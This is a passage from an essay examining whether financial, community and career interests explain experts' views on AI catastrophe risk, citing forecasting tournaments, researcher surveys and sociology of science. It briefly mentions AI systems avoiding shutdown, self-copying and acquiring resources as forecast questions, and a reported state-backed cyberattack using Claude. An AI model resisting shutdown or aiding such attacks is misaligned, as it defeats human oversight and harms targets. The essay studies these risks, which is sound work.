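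Musk's support for SB 1047 and Anthropic's cautious approval of it are exceptions. One could say that xAI was behind its rivals and hoped the law would slow them down, or that Anthropic's customers value a reputation for caution. Both suggestions are plausible, but with only five companies, anyone could explain every case by adding a new factor for each exception. MacKenzie had the same problem when he compared Pearson with Yule. A fairer test would be to estimate what the next federal bill would cost each company, predict each company's position from that, and publish the predictions before the companies announce their positions.

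### Employees who speak

Sinclair's line is about individuals, but OpenAI is an unusually clear case of a company using money to discourage criticism. Until 2024 it asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that year because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, did not sign, although he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists reported it.

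These agreements are evidence of a financial interest, which anyone can establish without knowing what a former employee thinks about AI. They show that money could keep people quiet, but not that it changed their minds. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They evidently held views they did not want their employer to link to them.

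More than a hundred current and former staff of leading AI companies publicly urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, though most of those companies opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned the same year. According to The State of AI, he described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

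If employees invented their fears to promote their company's products, they should lose interest in those fears after leaving. These people did the opposite, which fits Sinclair's idea that a job discourages warnings. But worried people are also more likely to resign. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are worried and 20 of them leave. The worried share of those who remain falls from 40 to 25 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Yoshua Bengio advised people in October 2026 to leave the leading companies if they put safety first. If many such people follow his advice, their departures alone will make the companies' staff less worried on average.

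If a survey found that an AI company's employees expected much faster progress than the public did, profit would be only one possible explanation. Employees who own shares stand to gain from rapid progress, so they may be too ready to expect it. They also see the technology before the public does, and people who expected little from AI probably didn't apply to work there. One could separate these explanations by comparing employees who joined in the same year and do similar work but own very different numbers of shares.

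Someone can expect rapid progress in AI without worrying about it. But most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe start from the premise that it will become extremely capable. Employees who profit from believing in powerful AI therefore have a financial reason to accept that premise, as well as a reason to reject the conclusion.

### Company money in universities

Many academics also depend on company money, although they seem better placed to judge AI independently. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The Abdallas compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of medical research.

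For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. About a quarter of the papers from 2008 and 2009 had ties to companies, compared with more than half of those from 2018 and 2019. Only 1 per cent of the papers discussed possible harm from the research. This suggests that the field as a whole neglected harms, but too few papers discussed them to tell whether authors with company ties neglected them more than others. Even a difference between the two groups wouldn't show what the authors believed, since a paper on improving image recognition may have no place for its author's opinion on extinction.

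The evidence of pressure on researchers whom companies employ is more direct. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or take her name off it, and she lost her job in the dispute that followed, though Google said she had resigned. Emily Bender, her co-author at the University of Washington, was free to publish it, but some of the other co-authors removed their names because their employer required it. Their employment therefore affected whether they could sign the paper. The paper was about harms such as bias and environmental damage, so the case also shows that companies may discourage warnings that have nothing to do with extinction.

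### When people make these accusations, and what they achieve

Accusations of capture tend to come when governments are considering new rules. Andreessen published his essay three weeks after Altman appeared before the Senate and one week after leading researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction. Ng and LeCun spoke around the time President Biden issued an order on AI safety and Britain held an international summit on it. Sacks attacked Anthropic two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. This timing fits Woolgar's observation that people attribute interests to one another as moves in a dispute.

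The accusers have interests as well. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies, and LeCun worked for Meta while it was promoting its open models. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, but TechCentral.ie quotes him in 2026 still defending open models and objecting to "blocking the spread of knowledge". His Meta salary therefore can't explain why he still holds this view, though he has since started his own AI company. On the other side, Hashim edits a publication whose parent organisation receives grants from donors worried about AI.

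An accusation can also help the accuser's cause. In a later essay, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used the story of Baptists and bootleggers to justify its political spending, which it presented as a defence of entrepreneurs against established companies. The firm has a reason to want fewer rules for the start-ups it has invested in, just as Anthropic's position in the market may give Anthropic a reason to want more rules.

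Anthropic responded to Sacks by stressing its common ground with the government. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei also associated his views with those of Vice President JD Vance, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Whether or not the accusation was true, it gave Anthropic a reason to emphasise its loyalty.

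In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out a largely automated cyberattack. After Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports. LeCun also called the studies behind such warnings dubious, a separate and more useful criticism. Anthropic would have had the same commercial interest whether the attack was real, exaggerated or invented, so Murphy needed technical evidence from Anthropic and the reported targets to find out which it was.

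## Community membership as an explanation of who fears AI catastrophe

Many of the people who most fear an AI catastrophe read the same websites, attend the same conferences and know one another. They often belong to one or both of two overlapping communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists. Effective altruism began in Oxford around 2010, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, among others, set out to persuade people to give more to the charities that do the most good. Many effective altruists later became longtermists, who hold that protecting the distant future is one of the most important things anyone can do now. The rationalists gather around LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 after years of warning about AI.

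Critics say that people join communities devoted to charity or clear thinking, then pick up the fear of AI catastrophe from other members. Some members recognise part of this in themselves. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, quote the forecaster Peter McCluskey, who had spent so much time on LessWrong that he mostly forgot that some smart people considered recent AI progress hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. Yet he thought in 2022 that people underrated AI, and its progress since then has supported that view. Mixing only with people who agree may therefore leave someone bad at defending a belief that is correct.

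### The culture of AI safety

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study threats to humanity's survival have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. To find out how these communities sustain themselves, they began in 2022 by looking at who the FTX Future Fund was paying, then examined four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

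In their account, the activities that produce the community's knowledge also bring in new members. They imagine a computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. Newcomers tend to read the same few books, including Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think the problem is urgent. Career programmes and fellowships help members into companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how outsiders think about AI.

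*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and concludes from it that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and may come to think too much alike. It proposes that researchers document their work publicly so that outsiders can challenge it. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics Part 1* focuses more on money, arguing that large prizes and new university institutes give the community's ideas more authority than they would otherwise have.

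Ahmed and colleagues described how people come to share a belief, but did not test whether the community changed anyone's mind. Their imagined student might have come to fear AI without the group, or she might have joined because she already feared it. They also chose not to examine other communities. Scholars of AI ethics have their own conferences, prizes and favourite books, so such features alone cannot explain why one community fears extinction and another does not.

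Treating AI safety as one culture may also make its members look more united than they are. Potter made this complaint about Wynne's study of Cambridge physicists. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who disagreed with the standard views more than the interviewers had expected. A forum summary of *Big Picture AI Safety* lists insularity and a lack of independent thought among the mistakes these experts saw in their own community, though the experts may still have been conforming themselves.

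### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), make a broader claim about where these communities got their ideas. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and singularitarians expect machines more intelligent than people to transform the world.

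Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle of ideologies motivates much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work people can do. They trace its values to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, who use the language of safety to avoid responsibility for the harm their systems do. They recommend building systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety procedures for those. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on this argument and the study by Ahmed and colleagues, and argues that the rise of AI safety makes anti-Black racism in AI harder to address.

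In 2023, when the acronym was new, the sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it linked people the way a conspiracy theory does and overlooked left-wing transhumanists. Ozy Brennan objected in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024 that it lumped together groups with very different beliefs. Gebru and Torres don't claim that everyone in these movements agrees. As Globaia notes in a summary for general readers, their claim is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection with those ideologies. This focus on ideologies makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for explaining why a particular engineer believes what she does.

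The argument also explains fear of AI poorly, because the bundle includes both people who welcome superintelligence and people who fear it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans to merge with superintelligent machines and looks forward to it. Yudkowsky, who once called himself a singularitarian, expects such machines to kill everyone. A shared ideology could explain why both took superintelligence seriously decades before most computer scientists did, but by the Leibniz principle it cannot explain why one is hopeful and the other afraid.

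Proof that these communities' ideas descend from eugenics would be a reason to check whether eugenicist assumptions survive in what the communities now say and build. It would not show that their fear of AI catastrophe is unfounded, just as Pearson's belief in eugenics does not invalidate correlation.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute measured the disagreement in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people who predicted political and economic events unusually well in earlier competitions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made them famous, helped run the tournament.

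The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was 12 per cent and the superforecasters' was 2.13 per cent. The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for extinction from nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much.

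According to the institute's report on the tournament, about 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. Comparing the groups in this way resembles Shapin's comparison of phrenologists with fellows of the Royal Society of Edinburgh, and has the same weakness. The experts and superforecasters also differed in what they knew about AI and how they were used to making forecasts, so meetups may have had little effect on their estimates.

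In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts whose dates had passed. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had on average given what happened a probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The experts had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If belonging to their community had led the experts to exaggerate the speed of AI, we would expect them to have predicted faster progress than occurred, not slower. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters who did well on short-term questions did not clearly agree on the risk of extinction.

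### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk. The institute therefore recruited 22 people for a longer debate in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. To find the eleven concerned participants, the organisers looked for people who put the risk above 10 per cent and could explain why. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

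The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might bring them closer. At the end, each group could state the other's main arguments well.

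| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100: at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same: at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
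| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the debate itself changed people's estimates even less than the medians show. The sceptics' changes were tiny and went in both directions.

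Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and asked for forecasts on the best of them. Among the questions that would have answers by 2030, the one most likely to reduce disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In the pair for whom this question had a typical effect, the concerned participant and the sceptic started 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more, while a no would narrow it to about 19. Together they put the chance of a yes at about 22 per cent, which makes the expected gap about 21.5 points, only about 5 per cent smaller than at the start.

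Evidence could still have a large influence on these people despite this small figure, which is an average over both possible answers to a single question. Nobody asked participants how they would respond to several surprises at once. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent also cannot expect to change her mind much without being inconsistent. If she thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that she would later put it above 1 per cent, her estimate should already be higher than 0.1 per cent.

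### Why so little changed

Group loyalty is one possible explanation. A concerned participant who dropped to 1 per cent might have had to justify the change to friends and colleagues, as might a superforecaster who rose to 20 per cent. But everyone had an alias in the report, which made it easier to change sides privately. More than half the concerned group moved towards the sceptics, though not far enough to leave their own camp. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views. Such people have usually met the obvious objections already, so their stubbornness is weak evidence of how easily a typical member of either community would change her mind.

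Different starting assumptions could keep the groups apart even if loyalty to a community played no part. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a concerned person puts it at 25 per cent. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The sceptic should move to 0.4 per cent and the concerned person to 57 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has more than doubled. In the actual debate, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong before everyone died. The concerned group started from the fate of the large animals that died out when humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for people to survive.

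The groups also had different standards of evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. Anyone who explains the disagreement by these standards needs evidence of them from other subjects, to avoid the circularity that Woolgar complained of. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* made the same point, arguing that if the concerned group accepts long theoretical arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. The institute has suggested testing this in other debates.

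On the evidence so far, different assumptions and standards explain more of the pattern than loyalty to a community does. The groups agreed closely on some questions, such as whether AI would outperform people at most work by 2100, and came much closer to agreeing when asked about the next thousand years. Many sceptics also considered a 1 per cent risk alarmingly high. People who were only supporting their side would have had little reason to agree with their opponents on these points. But their communities may have taught them their assumptions and standards.

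### The sceptics' communities

Superforecasters are also a highly selected community. Forecasting competitions reward accuracy on questions that are usually answered soon. In one large project that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most things stay roughly the same over such a period, so people who often predict upheaval lose points and don't become superforecasters. This selection for accuracy is a good reason to trust superforecasters about next year's elections, but it is less clear whether their habit of expecting little change also works over 77 years.

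People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, or who regard the question as a distraction, also have communities. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) treats AI safety and AI ethics as separate research silos that often use the same words for different purposes. Ahmed's study and Gebru and Torres's paper both appeared in the journal *First Monday*, in a special issue on AI and power. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf say in its introduction that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish (quoted in Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024). Someone who learns about AI from such colleagues will probably see talk of extinction as a way for the industry to change the subject. Another community, the "effective accelerationists", includes investors and engineers who want to build AI as fast as possible. They named themselves in opposition to effective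 altruism and have their own jokes, heroes and essays.

If community membership discredited the fear of AI, it would discredit these views equally. It would be more useful to compare the communities on whether their members can explain their opponents' arguments, and whether those who change their minds keep their friends.

### Culture without interests

A shared culture can explain why people hold a belief even when no one has an interest in holding it. A woman whose family doctor recommends a vaccine may trust him and take it. If she had grown up among people who distrusted doctors, she might have refused. Her surroundings explain her belief in the vaccine, but she gains no money or standing from it, and it may be reasonable for her to trust someone who knows more than she does.

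The debate produced unusually direct evidence of this kind of trust. One question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates by 2030. The concerned group would find this one of the most informative events, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would not change their estimates. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming worried, which the concerned group considered much less informative. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants would treat a change of mind by people whose reasoning they trusted as a sign of new evidence, and were not planning to follow the crowd. The study could not distinguish this from a wish to agree with one's peers.

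Community membership would become an interest explanation if people held or expressed a belief about AI risk for the sake of status, friends or a job. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that AI safety researchers have such an interest, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas superforecasters lose little by admitting a mistake. The first claim is plausible, but the second underestimates what superforecasters have at stake. Their reputation rests on careful forecasts based on past events, so they have a professional interest in that method being valued. They also risk little by giving a low probability of extinction, since nobody would be left to correct them if humanity died out.

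This explanation needs evidence that people lose status for doubting, and the evidence is mixed. In 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher who belongs to the community and takes the risk seriously, published a long list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk, and LessWrong readers voted it well above most posts. The economist Robin Hanson shared a blog with Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed, argued with him at length about a sudden AI takeover, and remained unconvinced without becoming an outcast. But both were already well known. A newcomer who depends on the community for friends and housing may have more reason to keep her doubts to herself, though nobody has measured how many newcomers do.

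### People who arrive worried and people who become worried

Communities can attract people who already worry about AI, as well as cause people to worry. Someone might read an old warning about AI, such as the 1960 one by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes, or watch an AI system do her own job. She may then look for others who are worried and find LessWrong, in which case her membership would result from her belief.

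But these communities also try hard to persuade people. *Now What?*, a LessWrong essay for people who want to build up the field, describes the common reasoning that anyone who recruits two people like herself has multiplied her impact. The essay points out that if everyone followed this reasoning, nobody would do the research.

Surveys of effective altruists by the research organisation Rethink Priorities offer some evidence that members' priorities change after they join. Many members who switched to a different main cause moved from global poverty towards AI and other threats to the long-term future, and the most involved members give AI risk the highest priority. Persuasion could explain this pattern, but so could filtering, since members who find the AI arguments silly may go to fewer meetings, or leave and stop answering surveys.

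University groups could help to show whether communities persuade people to fear AI catastrophe or attract people who already do. Students don't usually choose a university because of when an AI safety group started there. A researcher could therefore compare computer science students who arrived shortly before a group started with those who arrived shortly after, at many universities, including students who never joined. If the later students were more worried than students at similar universities without a new group, the group had probably persuaded some of them. If they were no more worried, but the group's members were, the group had mainly brought together people who already shared the fear.

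## Careers and disciplines as an explanation of where researchers stand

Researchers spend years building particular skills, and a new theory can make those skills more or less valuable. Andrew Pickering, a particle physicist who became a sociologist at Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, used this professional interest to explain how physicists settled a dispute in the 1970s. The same kind of interest might explain some of the disagreement about AI risk among people who build AI systems, people who try to make them safe, and people who study their effects on society.

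### Charm and colour

In November 1974 two American laboratories announced a new particle that survived far longer than physicists expected of anything so heavy. Supporters of the "charm" model said it contained a new kind of quark (quarks make up particles such as protons). Supporters of the "colour" model said it contained only familiar quarks, but that a property of quarks called colour, which had cancelled out in every particle known until then, did not cancel out in this one. By the middle of 1976 almost all particle physicists favoured charm.

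Pickering agreed that experiments influenced this outcome but, as Ylikoski explains, held that no result had conclusively refuted colour and that its supporters could have interpreted the data in ways that saved it. He therefore compared the work physicists could do with each model. Theorists had recently developed gauge theory, a branch of quantum field theory, and physicists who adopted charm could use gauge theory to solve puzzles about the new particles. The colour model could also account for the results, but its solutions were unconnected to the work most physicists were already doing.

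He called his explanation "opportunism in context". Each physicist has certain resources, such as access to a detector or mastery of a theory, and looks for problems where those resources are useful. A theorist who can do something constructive with an experimental result is unlikely to spend long looking for faults in the experiment. These choices could favour charm over colour without anyone intending it. As more people worked on charm, they published more results in its favour, and it looked like a success. Colour looked like a dead end partly because so few people were working on it.

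Pickering was explaining physicists' choice of what to work on, and did not claim that they thought charm was true because it suited them. Outsiders may miss the difference because they tend to assume that scientists work on the theory they find most plausible. Many physicists probably did believe in charm, and they had good reason to. In 1976 experimenters found further particles that the model had predicted, which would have impressed even someone who had never used gauge theory.

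Ylikoski considers the model underdeveloped because it leaves out credibility. A physicist gains little by building on a result that her colleagues distrust, however well it suits her skills. Researchers can also change their investments, but doing so is difficult. Nigel Gilbert pointed out in his study of radar researchers that a scientist who takes up a new topic has to learn new techniques, adapt or replace her equipment, and perhaps neglect the contacts and reputation she built on the old one. An AI researcher who decides in mid-career that her field has been working on the wrong problem faces similar difficulties.

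### Three kinds of investment

Machine-learning researchers have built their careers on designing and training systems that learn from data. They would lose a great deal if governments halted this work or the public came to see it as reckless, and they would also lose if the methods turned out to be weak. They therefore have an interest in believing that AI will be very powerful and that ordinary engineering can keep it under control.

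The best-known exceptions are at the top of the field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for work on the same methods. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe as 0 per cent and Hinton's as about 50 per cent. By the Leibniz principle, their shared investment in those methods cannot explain why they disagree.

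AI safety researchers know how to test models for deception, examine their inner workings, or supervise systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. These skills are worth more if AI is dangerous and the danger can be reduced. If career interests explain beliefs, then safety researchers should consider the risk serious and think that research can lower it. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an exception. He puts the risk at nearly 100 per cent and campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence because he has lost confidence that research like his own will succeed in time. Quintin Pope, who won a prize for arguing against one of the main reasons for alarm, is an exception in the other direction.

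Many AI ethics researchers trained in law or social science, and others specialise in measuring fairness. They can show that a hiring program rejects qualified women, or find out how much a company pays the people who label its data. These skills suit harms that have victims and leave records, but are less useful for studying a machine that nobody has built. The model therefore predicts that ethics researchers will give priority to present harms and distrust talk of extinction. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works on AI ethics, is an exception, because she argues that ordinary harms could accumulate and weaken society until a catastrophe becomes possible.

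### What machine-learning researchers say

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It asked them to suppose that someone eventually builds machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to give probabilities for how good or bad the long-run result would be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 38 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. Superforecasters, who have no careers in machine learning to protect, had given a median of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100. The questions were different, but if a career in machine learning made people dismiss the danger, we would expect the researchers to give lower estimates than the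 superforecasters.

The breakdowns also give little support to an explanation by careers. Respondents in universities and in industry both gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome, though industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about an extremely good one (12.75 per cent against 10). In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) add that seniority had little effect on the estimates. Where respondents had studied as undergraduates mattered more. On questions specifically about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, those who had studied in Asia had a median of 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had studied in Europe and North America, a difference that their professional skills do not obviously explain.

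Forecasts also changed quickly. In 2022 a similar group gave such machines an even chance of being feasible by 2060, and by the 2023 survey the date was 2047. The value of respondents' training can't have changed much in fourteen months, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. On this question, people changed their forecasts in response to new evidence, whatever their professional investments. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, however, stayed at 5 per cent.

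Pickering's distinction between conviction and choice of work fits another result better. AI Impacts gave respondents a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for when that is not what they want. About 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Professional interest could explain this, since a researcher can accept that a problem is important and still prefer one she knows how to solve. The result could also have nothing to do with professional interest, because a hard problem may be a poor use of effort now if the tools for solving it don't exist yet.

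### Safety researchers compared with everyone else

A survey of conference authors includes few safety researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and received 111 replies. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
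|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first two rows match the model's predictions. However, the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers Field surveyed came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also paid for the study.

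The third row does not fit the prediction. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and the people who build machine-learning systems were the most doubtful that current methods could produce it. In a larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76 per cent of 475 members of the main American AI society also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. These doubts could be said to serve researchers' interests, because a field that needs new ideas needs more researchers, but then confidence and doubt would both count as evidence of the same interest, and Woolgar's complaint about flexible explanations would be justified.

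O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the largest of these surveys in the summer of 2024, receiving 4,260 responses from people who had written AI papers. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect from either company pay or professional interest. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 per cent against 4 per cent), which is surprising if hype benefits their employers. None of the reported differences between firms and universities concerned extinction.

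Researchers' expectations of AI divided them more clearly. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for 2 per cent of those who agreed and 10 per cent of the others. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the same expectation apparently leads some people to worry about AI and others to want it sooner.

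Surveys of general optimism fit the model only partly. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33 per cent of practitioners and 10 per cent of the public viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. The Pew Research Center's comparable figures, published in 2025, were 56 per cent of experts and 17 per cent of the public. The samples differ too much to show a fall in optimism. In both surveys, people who work with AI were more hopeful than the public, but in the newer one most practitioners did not have a favourable view of the technology they earn a living from. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe, 41 per cent fell into a group that saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 21 per cent were simply positive.

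### Stake, knowledge or selection

Field explains the gap between safety researchers and others by differences in what they know. He asked respondents how familiar they were with several technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different aims tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another was "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew this term well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature rather than rejecting it.

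The link is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The influence may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, to test whether experts react differently to different arguments for AI safety. Three of the passages warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. This counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, though reading for five minutes is very different from spending years in a field.

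A sceptic could also reverse Field's explanation. The safety researchers in his sample knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts, so the sceptic could argue that they might be alarmed because they don't know how the systems work. Anyone who explains one side's view by ignorance has to say why the other side's ignorance matters less.

AI Impacts found a similar pattern with a similar problem. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of superhuman machines gave extinction or a similar disaster a median probability of 9 per cent, while those who had thought little gave it 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think a lot about the subject because they are worried. On the more general question about good and bad outcomes, both groups gave the worst outcome a median of 5 per cent.

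Selection alone could produce the differences in Field's table. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI students expect a catastrophe, and 40 of them go into safety research along with 10 students who don't expect one. Then 80 per cent of the new safety researchers already expect a catastrophe on their first day at work, though a critic might later attribute this view to their careers. Their professional interest may then make the view harder to give up.

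The effect of seniority can help tell these explanations apart. If protecting an investment shapes researchers' views, the effect should grow as they invest more, whereas selection happens when they enter the field. The finding that seniority made little difference therefore counts against career stake as an explanation among machine-learning researchers. It is not decisive, because a doctoral student has her whole future career at stake, and the most heavily invested researchers may be missing from such surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports an earlier survey of the same kind, found that respondents had published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities. No comparable figures exist on whether safety researchers grow more worried with experience.

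### Changing position at a cost

Some researchers have adopted views that devalue their own work. When Hinton began to warn about AI in 2023, he said part of him regretted his life's work. Bengio told the BBC he felt lost. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued for decades that machines like today's would not come close to human thought. That year he described the collapse of this belief as traumatic and said he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity.

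People have also moved in the opposite direction. In his doctoral research, Alexander Turner proved theorems about when an ideally rational agent would seek power, and people worried about AI often cited them. He later argued that the theorems have little bearing on the systems companies actually train, and that several common arguments for catastrophe are wrong. His criticism made his best-known work less important to his chosen field.

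Such cases show that a professional interest does not determine what someone believes, but they are poor evidence of how often it keeps people from changing their minds. Journalists report when a famous scientist changes his mind, but nobody counts the doctoral students who do so, or the researchers who have doubts but keep working on the same topic. Estimating a rate would require selecting a group of researchers in advance and following all of them.

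How much a researcher risks by changing position also depends on career stage and timing. Hinton was 75 and had already won his field's highest award. According to Gilbert's account of science, experienced researchers take up risky topics more readily than students, whose supervisors usually advise them to choose safe ones. Hinton and Bengio suffered losses when they changed position, but they also gained a much larger audience. A machine-learning student who turned to catastrophic risk in 2014 risked her career. A student who does so in 2026 can apply for part of a billion dollars in grants, so her decision is much weaker evidence that an argument persuaded her.

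### AI ethics against AI safety

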